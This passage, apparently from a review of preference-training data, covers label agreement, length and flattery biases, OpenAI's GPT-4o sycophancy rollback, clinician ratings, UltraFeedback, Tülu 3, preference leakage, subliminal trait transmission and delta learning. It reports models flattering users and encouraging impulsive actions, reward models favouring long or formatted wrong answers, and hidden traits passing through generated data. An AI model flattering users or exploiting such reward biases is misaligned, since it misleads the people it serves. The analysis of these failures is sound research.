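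Suppose that five annotators chose at random from the six options, $-3$, $-2$, $-1$, $1$, $2$ and $3$. At least three would be on the same side of zero, and any three on the same side are within two points of each other, so this filter would never discard a pair. Averaged over all possible combinations, the three retained labels would have a kappa above 0.8, the level that Wang and colleagues at Nvidia treat as strong reliability. The 0.890 is therefore very weak evidence of how often people agree, although their annotators clearly weren't guessing, since reward models trained on the labels do well on independent tests.

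### Why people reward length, confidence and flattery

Adding labellers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. A labeller compares two texts without seeing the consequences of either. Length, neat formatting and a confident tone are obvious, whereas checking a fact takes work. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

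Careful labelling doesn't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 70B reward model on their English-language labels and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with one that contains a deliberate error. When both answers were short, the reward model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the correct one short, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, and adding headings and lists to the wrong answer reduced it to 54.9%. The accuracy of a reward model trained on the labels for other languages fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%. Longer answers are often better, so the English-language model may have learned that pattern from sound judgements and applied it where it doesn't hold.

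Instructions to labellers can also create biases. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility about what can be known. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible.

Flattery is a particular danger when the labeller is also the user. Someone who asks about their own business plan may prefer the answer that praises it, while a contractor judging the same answers has no stake in the plan. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this pattern, called sycophancy, as the result of tailoring answers to the quirks of human evaluators instead of improving the answers. User feedback is still valuable, because users know best what they wanted from an answer.

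### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

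The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes only the ratings, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

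User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted this was "the wrong call".

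A defender of human judgement could reply that people noticed the problem before launch. They knew how the model was meant to behave and had spent time with it, whereas a thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like theirs even when the user metrics look good.

### When clinicians choose

Medical professionals judging medical answers should be less easily misled than ordinary users. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians saw two answers to a medical question, without knowing which models had written them, and picked the better one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant that the answer could mislead someone or was dangerous, and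 it counted as a failure. The table shows results for six of the 12 models ranked.

| Model | Preference rank | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12, and the second least popular had one of the lowest. But the models didn't all answer the same questions, so the table can't show which is the most dangerous. Specialists chose models relevant to their own work, and models that could process images, such as GPT-4o, also had to interpret heart traces, where 86.9% of answers failed for accuracy. Heart traces don't explain the favourite's failures, because it wasn't tested on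 them, but harder written cases might.

A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing two answers to the same question, scored by the same clinician. Across about 5,160 comparisons, the clinician chose the safer answer 54% of the time, saw no difference in safety 42% of the time, and chose the less safe answer 4% of the time. When they did see a difference, they chose the safer answer about 93% of the time.

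This is more favourable to human judgement than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians who liked an answer may also have scored it generously. The larger problem is the 42% of choices that contain no information about which answer is safer, because a model trained on them would learn about something other than safety.

That something else may be presentation. Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure on which 0 means no better than chance. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly above the 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy. They call the first group "surface" features, which seems a poor label for completeness, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily.

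### Experts, written criteria and separate labels

The clinical results suggest that hiring experts isn't enough, though expertise seems to help. When Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained a reward model only on their general-purpose labels, it scored 69.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding the labels from science and coding specialists raised the score to 73.7%. It also increased the number of training pairs from about 18,600 to 32,400, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

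The experts' instructions matter as well. A reward model trained only on the coding labels picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having asked the software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench counts only correctness. If they're right, the reward model learned the preferences the engineers were asked to give.

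Scoring each criterion separately makes such trade-offs visible, and these scores revealed failures that the clinicians' overall choices had hidden. Elhassan and colleagues propose using the scores to correct the choices by reversing the label when a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the ranking of the models. But at most about 6% of the choices in the same-question comparisons would qualify, and pairs with equal scores would keep their labels. Even with written criteria, clinicians agreed only moderately on harmlessness and less on accuracy.

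The best evidence for collecting separate safety and helpfulness labels comes from HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, a conflict that a single "better" label would hide. A reward model trained on both sets of labels could learn both goals, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportion of each. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

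InstructGPT illustrates the problem with relying on one overall ranking. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. As a result, the model usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

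Even with separate labels, the data still needs examples of good behaviour. Anthropic had red-teamers pick the more harmful answer, which steered conversations towards worse and worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have people choose the better answer instead. Nvidia avoided the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by excluding unsafe prompts from HelpSteer3-Preference, along with requests for medical, legal and financial advice. The dataset's labels are among the most carefully collected available, but they offer little guidance on when a model should refuse.

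## The case for answers from stronger models

Careful human labels are expensive, and they can't improve the answers being compared. If a model never explains well why a smoke alarm is chirping, a labeller comparing its samples can only reward the least bad one. Supporters of external data propose adding answers from a more capable model, which probably knows that a low battery causes the chirp. They also argue that a pool of different models gives more variety than repeated samples from one model, and that models can produce this data far more cheaply than people can.

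Using stronger models saves time and money mainly on labelling, since models write the answers in most human-labelled datasets too. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback, which has more than a million scores from GPT-4, partly because open-source researchers lacked the time and money for human labelling on that scale. They also expect AI labels to improve as the labelling models do.

### How UltraFeedback works

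The prompts come from six public collections, which include conversations with ChatGPT, questions built on false premises and exercises from academic datasets. Cui and colleagues also used questions from TruthfulQA. Some later developers removed these before training on the data because TruthfulQA is a common benchmark.

The pool of 17 models ranges from GPT-4 down to weak older models such as Pythia-12B, and includes some model families at several sizes. If neat bullet points came only from GPT-4, a reward model could learn to reward bullet points. When a large and a small model from one family write in the same style, that style appears in both good and bad answers, so a reward model gains less by relying on it. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, which varied the answers further. Each prompt went to four models drawn from the 17, so GPT-4 answered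 only about 24% of the prompts, and "answers from stronger models" describes the dataset only loosely.

GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together. Following written standards, it rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness, and explained its scores. Scoring these qualities separately may have helped. On one set of human preferences, a reward model trained with the separate scores predicted people's choices 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for one trained with a single overall score, but the two were almost level on three other sets. Cui and colleagues also had three students judge 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, with ties allowed, about as often as the students agreed with each other.

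To build DPO pairs for its version of the dataset, Argilla averages each answer's scores. It marks the answer with the highest average as chosen and a random lower-scoring answer as rejected. Without ties, the second-best of the four answers is the rejected one in a third of pairs, so many pairs contain two decent answers.

Cui and colleagues used the data, together with some human-labelled datasets, to train a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning to UltraLM, a 13B model. UltraLM's average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, as judged by GPT-4. But UltraLM wrote its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the external answers influenced it only through the reward model. The result therefore supports using the pool for its judgements more than for training a model directly on its answers.

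### What Tülu 3 adds

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) updated this recipe for its Tülu 3 models. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024).

The DPO stage reuses prompts from SFT and adds new ones, some with extra constraints such as a word limit. The pool of 22 outside models ranges from a 1.8B model to GPT-4o. Four of these models answer each prompt, GPT-4o scores the answers for the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and Argilla's rule picks the pair. This version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, which helps counter the bias toward long answers.

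Lambert and colleagues also used the trained model's own answers. In 19,444 pairs, one answer comes from the Tülu model after SFT and the other from an outside model. They call these pairs on-policy, but under the definition used here they are external data, because the trained model wrote only one of the two answers. Outside models wrote both answers in another 96,911 pairs that reuse SFT prompts. The pairs labelled on-policy make up about 7% of the 271,409 pairs in the final mixture for the 8B model. Stronger models also influenced the answers Tülu wrote itself, since GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the answers in its new synthetic SFT datasets, according to Ai2's release announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024).

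One part of the mixture is built without a judge. For example, if a prompt asks for smoke-alarm instructions in three sentences, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to relax the limit, and a good answer to the relaxed prompt becomes the rejected answer to the original. Nearly 20,000 such pairs improved the 8B model's ability to follow precise instructions. Similar attempts for mathematics and coding improved neither skill.

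The team tested several ingredients separately:

- Using the same prompts, they compared pairs written entirely by outside models with sets that included the trained model's own answers. Including its own answers raised the average score.
- Adding new prompts helped. Making more pairs from the same prompts didn't, even when the number of pairs grew from 64,000 to 383,000.
- The choice of AI judge hardly mattered. With five different judges labelling the same 10,000 prompts and their answers, the trained models' averages ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.
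- Keeping the prompts of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref but replacing the answers and labels with new ones improved all three datasets.

The last result is the best evidence here for stronger generators, although GPT-4o replaced the original labellers at the same time as newer models replaced the old generators. The new answers probably account for much of the gain on UltraFeedback, because its original labels came from GPT-4 and swapping one capable AI judge for another made so little difference. The full Tülu 3 mixture also beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by more at 70B, perhaps because most of UltraFeedback's generators were weaker than the 70B model.

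### Comparisons of whole datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which preceded Tülu 3, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the 13B model Tülu 2 separately on each of 14 datasets. They averaged each trained model's scores over six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Pairs | Average |
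|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Stack Exchange | People | Website users | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| orca_dpo_pairs (Argilla's cleaned version) | A stronger and a weaker model | An AI judge | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024 release) | Many models | Website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 |

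UltraFeedback clearly performed best, despite being much smaller than some of the other datasets. But strong chosen answers alone don't seem to be enough, because orca_dpo_pairs gained only 0.4 points, less than the 1.2 gained by HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset with 9,270 pairs. Ivison and colleagues used a version of orca_dpo_pairs that Argilla had cleaned by having an AI judge recheck the labels and reverse some of them, but the stronger model's answer is still preferred in most pairs.

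Ivison and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting UltraFeedback's generators into three groups by the average score GPT-4 gave them. They built 10,000 pairs from each group, with both answers in each pair from that group. The trained model scored 57.3 with pairs from the strongest group (which included GPT-4), 58.1 with pairs from the middle group, and 57.5 with pairs from the weakest (which included Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B). These scores are so close that the strength of the generators can't have mattered much for this model.

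A supporter of strong generators could object that two strong answers may differ too little to teach anything. The weakest group's models have averages from 2.57 to 3.44, a wider spread than the strongest group's 4.12 to 4.50. This objection is close to the view that the gap between two answers matters more than their source, which gained support when pairs from weak models matched the results of Tülu 3. But the objection doesn't fit Ivison's numbers perfectly, because the middle group had the narrowest spread and the best result.

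The dataset comparison also casts doubt on the idea that a strong model's answers pass on its knowledge. Factual scores were 55.4 before training and between 54.7 and 55.7 after training on each of the 14 datasets. Truthfulness and instruction-following improved more. Preference pairs seem a poor way to teach a model new facts about batteries, though they can teach it to stop recommending the test button if it already knows about the battery.

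External pairs may also work better when the model being trained keeps writing its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues used five datasets to train models with DPO and to train reward models for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scored 0.7 points higher on average, and 62.2 against 61.0 on UltraFeedback. This is consistent with the case for on-policy answers, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

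### A newer comparison and its limits

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer models and datasets. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same SFT, trained each with DPO on five open datasets, and averaged the results across 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Approximate size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.09 | 56.55 |
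| Tülu 3 mixture | 273,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mixture | 44,000 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 (human-labelled) | 11,000 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The Tülu 3 mixture came first on both Llama and Qwen, which Djuhera and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tülu SFT data. It also came first among the five on six other models of 1B to 8B, each with its own SFT, so its lead doesn't depend on that data. The order below it is less stable. The ORPO mixture, a collection of high-scoring pairs from other open datasets, beat UltraFeedback on three of the eight models and lost on five.

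The datasets in the table differ in their prompts, labellers and size as well as their generators, so the top result for the newest and strongest pool can't be attributed to the generators alone. The Tülu 3 mixture is about 25 times as large as HelpSteer2. It also includes part of UltraFeedback, so those two datasets aren't independent.

The benchmarks may also favour the Tülu 3 mixture, because Lambert and colleagues chose it by its results on a set of development tests that includes eight of Djuhera's 14 benchmarks. On the other six, the mixture's lead over UltraFeedback shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.8 for Llama, and from 1.2 to almost nothing for Qwen. This may be partly because those six mostly test knowledge, reasoning and common sense, which preference training often changes little.

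The pairs are also noisier than you would expect from the recipes. A separate reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of the pairs in the four general-purpose datasets. Djuhera and colleagues drew on all five datasets to build UltraMix, keeping mainly clear prompts and pairs where the reward model agreed with the label. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture, but models trained on it scored higher, with 56.04 for Llama and 62.05 for Qwen. The team used no new generator, so the whole gain comes from selection. Some of it may be overfitting, because they added pairs after seeing where the first version lagged on the same benchmarks.

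A fair comparison of answer sources would use the same prompts, labeller and number of pairs for each. Sun and colleagues came close by using one preference model to label both UltraFeedback's answers and the trained model's own. They found that the better source depended on what the trained model could already do. Overall averages are even less reliable for judging safety, where answers from GPT-4o can do harm.

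### Judges related to the generator

Some of the apparent benefit of answers from stronger models may come from how researchers measure it. GPT-4 often helps to produce the training data and then judges the trained model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Leakage* that this inflates scores, because the trained model picks up habits of style and wording that the judge rates highly. The inflation can occur when the generator and the judge are the same model, when one is derived from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

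To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used each set of answers for SFT on a separate copy of a smaller "student" model, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on answers from model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

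$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. If the judges agree, it is zero.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B student | Qwen-2.5-14B student |
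|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large in both pairings that involve Gemini and nearly absent in the third, so leakage isn't inevitable when a model judges its own student. In another test, with students of several sizes, the bias was largest for the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn the generator's surface features, such as formatting. If so, researchers who experiment on small models are especially likely to overrate external data.

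About 85% of UltraFeedback's average gain in Ivison and colleagues' comparison came from truthfulness and instruction-following, where GPT-based judges did much of the scoring. UltraFeedback still improved Llama by 1.3 points and Qwen by 1.8 on Djuhera's benchmarks, which use fixed answers, automatic rules or program tests instead of an AI judge. These gains are real but smaller than the 4.2 points that Ivison and colleagues measured on a different model and set of tests.

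Human judges partly agree with AI judges. When Cui and colleagues compared the two on 266 pairs, people gave the team's models an average win rate of 64.3% and GPT-4 gave them 67.3%. The gap was much larger on some sets of prompts. GPT-4 gave the models a higher win rate than people did on UltraChat prompts (61.0% against 46.3%) but a lower one on Evol-Instruct prompts (57.1% against 68.1%).

### Hidden traits in generated answers

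Another objection is that a model's output can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model obsessed with cats, for example, can pass that obsession to a student model trained only on number sequences the first model wrote. They called this subliminal learning and reported it mainly where the two models shared a base model. If it happened with preference data, a developer could inspect every answer and still train an unwanted trait into the new model.

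The effect now looks much more fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else, trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples with SFT, and asked the student its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It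 also nearly vanished when they removed Qwen's standard opening instructions at test time, after which the model named the wolf in at most 13.1% of answers. Gemma 3 also showed subliminal learning, but Llama 3.1 didn't.

Calling the effect an "artifact" may be too dismissive. Many developers use LoRA, and they often train and deploy a model with the same opening instructions, which favours transmission. When Nief and colleagues used a ChatGPT-style instruction for both training and testing, the figure for the wolf reached 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there too because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

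The danger is still hypothetical for preference data, because these students learned by imitating numbers rather than by comparing answers. If transmission requires a shared base model, most of the generators in a mixed pool pose little risk. Tülu 3 is a partial exception, since its pool includes Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models and its trained models start from the same Llama 3.1 bases. But Nief and colleagues found no transmission in the Llama 3.1 family.

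## The view that the gap between two answers matters more than their source

Unlike the cases for a model's own answers and for answers from stronger models, a third view holds that the difference between the two answers in a pair matters more than who wrote them. Suppose one answer to the smoke-alarm question identifies the battery as the problem but doesn't explain how to replace it, and the other recommends putting the alarm in a drawer. A capable model could write a better answer than either, but it might still learn from the pair that finding the cause is better than hiding the noise, and go further in that direction than the chosen answer does.

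If this view is right, developers could improve a good model with answers from small, cheap ones. Researchers disagree about how to measure the gap and whether its apparent effect comes instead from the chosen answers being better.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave this view its name and tested it directly. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. They propose that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

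1. The chosen answer is no better than what the trained model can already write, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair still improves the model, beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

This says only that such pairs exist, which is much weaker than saying that every gap helps.

In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 headings per answer, and trained it on answers with fewer.

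| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the answers it imitated, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the answers in each pair. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can go too far. The model made nearly every word a heading, because nothing in the pairs showed it where to stop.

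They then tested a more realistic kind of quality. For 50,000 prompts, they paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers, labelled as preferred, with those of its 3B relative, and trained the 8B model on the pairs with DPO. The preferred answers were no better than what the 8B model could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but DPO training alone is unlikely to explain it, since reversing the labels lowered the score.

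### Matching Tülu 3 with small generators

The main test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Ai2 had trained on its Tülu 3 preference mixture. Geng and colleagues kept the mixture's prompts but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of the trained model |
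|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | (many models) | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the Tülu 3 mixture, though it also left the model easier to trick into harmful answers. Labelling the original mixture with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The new recipe had no labelling cost, and generating its answers took about 6% of the computation.

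"Weak" needs qualification, because Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the trained model on average but far better at mathematics, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against 31.2 for the trained model. Some of the trained model's 11-point gain on MATH could therefore be due to ordinary learning from a stronger model. Other gains are harder to explain that way. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its answers raised the trained model's score from 76.0 to 81.5. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 17.8 on AlpacaEval, but pairs built on its answers raised the trained model's score from 12.2 to 36.1. AlpacaEval alone accounts for about a third of the total gain.

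Geng and colleagues also varied the labels, the starting model and the training method. GPT-4o chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the "larger is better" rule gave 62.9. Training on answers from the same two generators raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached on its original preference data. Training Tülu with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gave 62.4.

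### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each model and the true rule are arrows in $d$-dimensional space, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true rule's. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away from the true rule, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

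The argument has four steps:

1. Both teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the chosen and rejected labels cancel and the student learns nothing.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the disagreements move the student along the difference between the two teachers' arrows, each scaled to length one.
3. The part of this difference that points towards the truth is $\cos 54^\circ - \cos 72^\circ = 0.588 - 0.309 = 0.279$. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is more accurate, however poor both are.
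4. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always close to right angles, so they rarely reinforce each other much.

Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the truth. The condition for improvement is

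$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ are the parts of the student's arrow and of the teachers' difference that lie at right angles to the truth. The first term is the useful signal. The second measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In the example, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs satisfy the condition when $d$ is above 2,000, although the student is better than both teachers.

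The theorem guarantees only a small improvement. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student in the example peaks at about 80.2% and then declines. With endless training it would end up at about 57%, below both teachers. The proof therefore depends on stopping training in time, and it can't explain the much larger gains in the language model experiments.

### How large the gap must be

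Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the gap using seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on answers from each of the 21 possible pairs, always treating the larger model's answers as the preferred ones. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model's results improved as the average gap in score widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 mixture and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs both lie beyond that point, which may be why training on them gave similar results.

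The quality of the chosen answer also mattered, up to a point. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the trained model, gave a smaller gain than expected from the gap alone. Once the generator was about as good as the trained model, stronger generators added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the trained model had already been through extensive SFT, so it had less to gain from more.

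The 0.55 is an average over a dataset. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap between two generators from the gap within a single pair. The gap within a pair can vary greatly from one pair to the next, even when the same two models wrote every pair. Geng and colleagues' results therefore help a developer decide which models to pair, but not which pairs to keep.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that wide gaps can be less informative, because a model soon learns to separate a good answer from a terrible one, and the pair then loses most of its weight in training. But every margin starts at zero, so the model first learns something even from an easy pair. The later loss of weight might explain why the gains level off, but not why some pairs do harm.

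*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case of such harm, in which pairs from a 7B search model and its 3B relative lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. Other pairs in that work had a real gap on average, since the larger models' answers were exactly right more often. But comparing answers with the correct ones could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers in the others were wrong. One wrong answer may still contain better reasoning than another, but coming from a larger model doesn't guarantee that.

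Two of the 21 Qwen pairings left the trained model worse than before. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones.

### When both answers become less likely

During training on those two datasets, the chosen answers became less likely along with the rejected ones. This is a known weakness of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to fall towards zero, citing eleven papers. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

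The logarithm also makes the rejected answer easier to move. In the smoke-alarm example, the drawer answer had a 0.5% chance. Halving that is a drop of only a quarter of a percentage point, but it lowers the answer's log-ratio by 0.69. The short battery answer would have to double from 28% to 56% to contribute as much to the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can therefore dominate training.

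The loss allows the chosen answer to become less likely, and one likely cause of this drop is similarity between the two answers. If they share most of their wording, a change that makes the rejected answer less likely tends to do the same to the chosen one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies that attribute the drop to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair worked as intended but also raised the probability of other answers with a similar meaning. The researchers suspect that, over a large dataset, such side effects can add up and make the chosen answers less likely.

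*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most answers to the one the model was already most likely to give. In the smoke-alarm example, that answer would be the wrong advice to hold down the test button. Mathematics is especially vulnerable to this effect because few answers to a problem are correct.

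Geng and colleagues suspect that falling probabilities do the most damage when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour, and that they do less damage when both answers are weak. They didn't test this explanation separately. The 72B, 32B and 14B models probably also write answers of similar quality, so the harm could come from the small gap between them. Tajwar and colleagues' Mistral experiment also showed that chosen answers don't always become less likely.

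### How Olmo 3 uses the idea

Ai2 adopted delta learning for its next open models, the 7B and 32B models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Geng and several co-authors worked on both projects, so this is more a larger application of the idea than an independent test.

One version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Few open models did this at the time, so Ai2 couldn't assemble a varied pool of generators as it had for Tülu 3. For 200,000 prompts, it instead paired answers from Qwen3 32B with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. On a 7B development model, DPO with such pairs raised the average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5.

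Unlike in the original hypothesis, the chosen answers came from a much stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which scores 83.2 on the same benchmarks, and the trained model didn't surpass it. The experiment shows that contrast can help where imitation fails. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the 7B model had already learned from better answers during SFT. The gains were uneven. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

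For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, Ai2 also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for another 7B development model.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer generators, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added for every prompt | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
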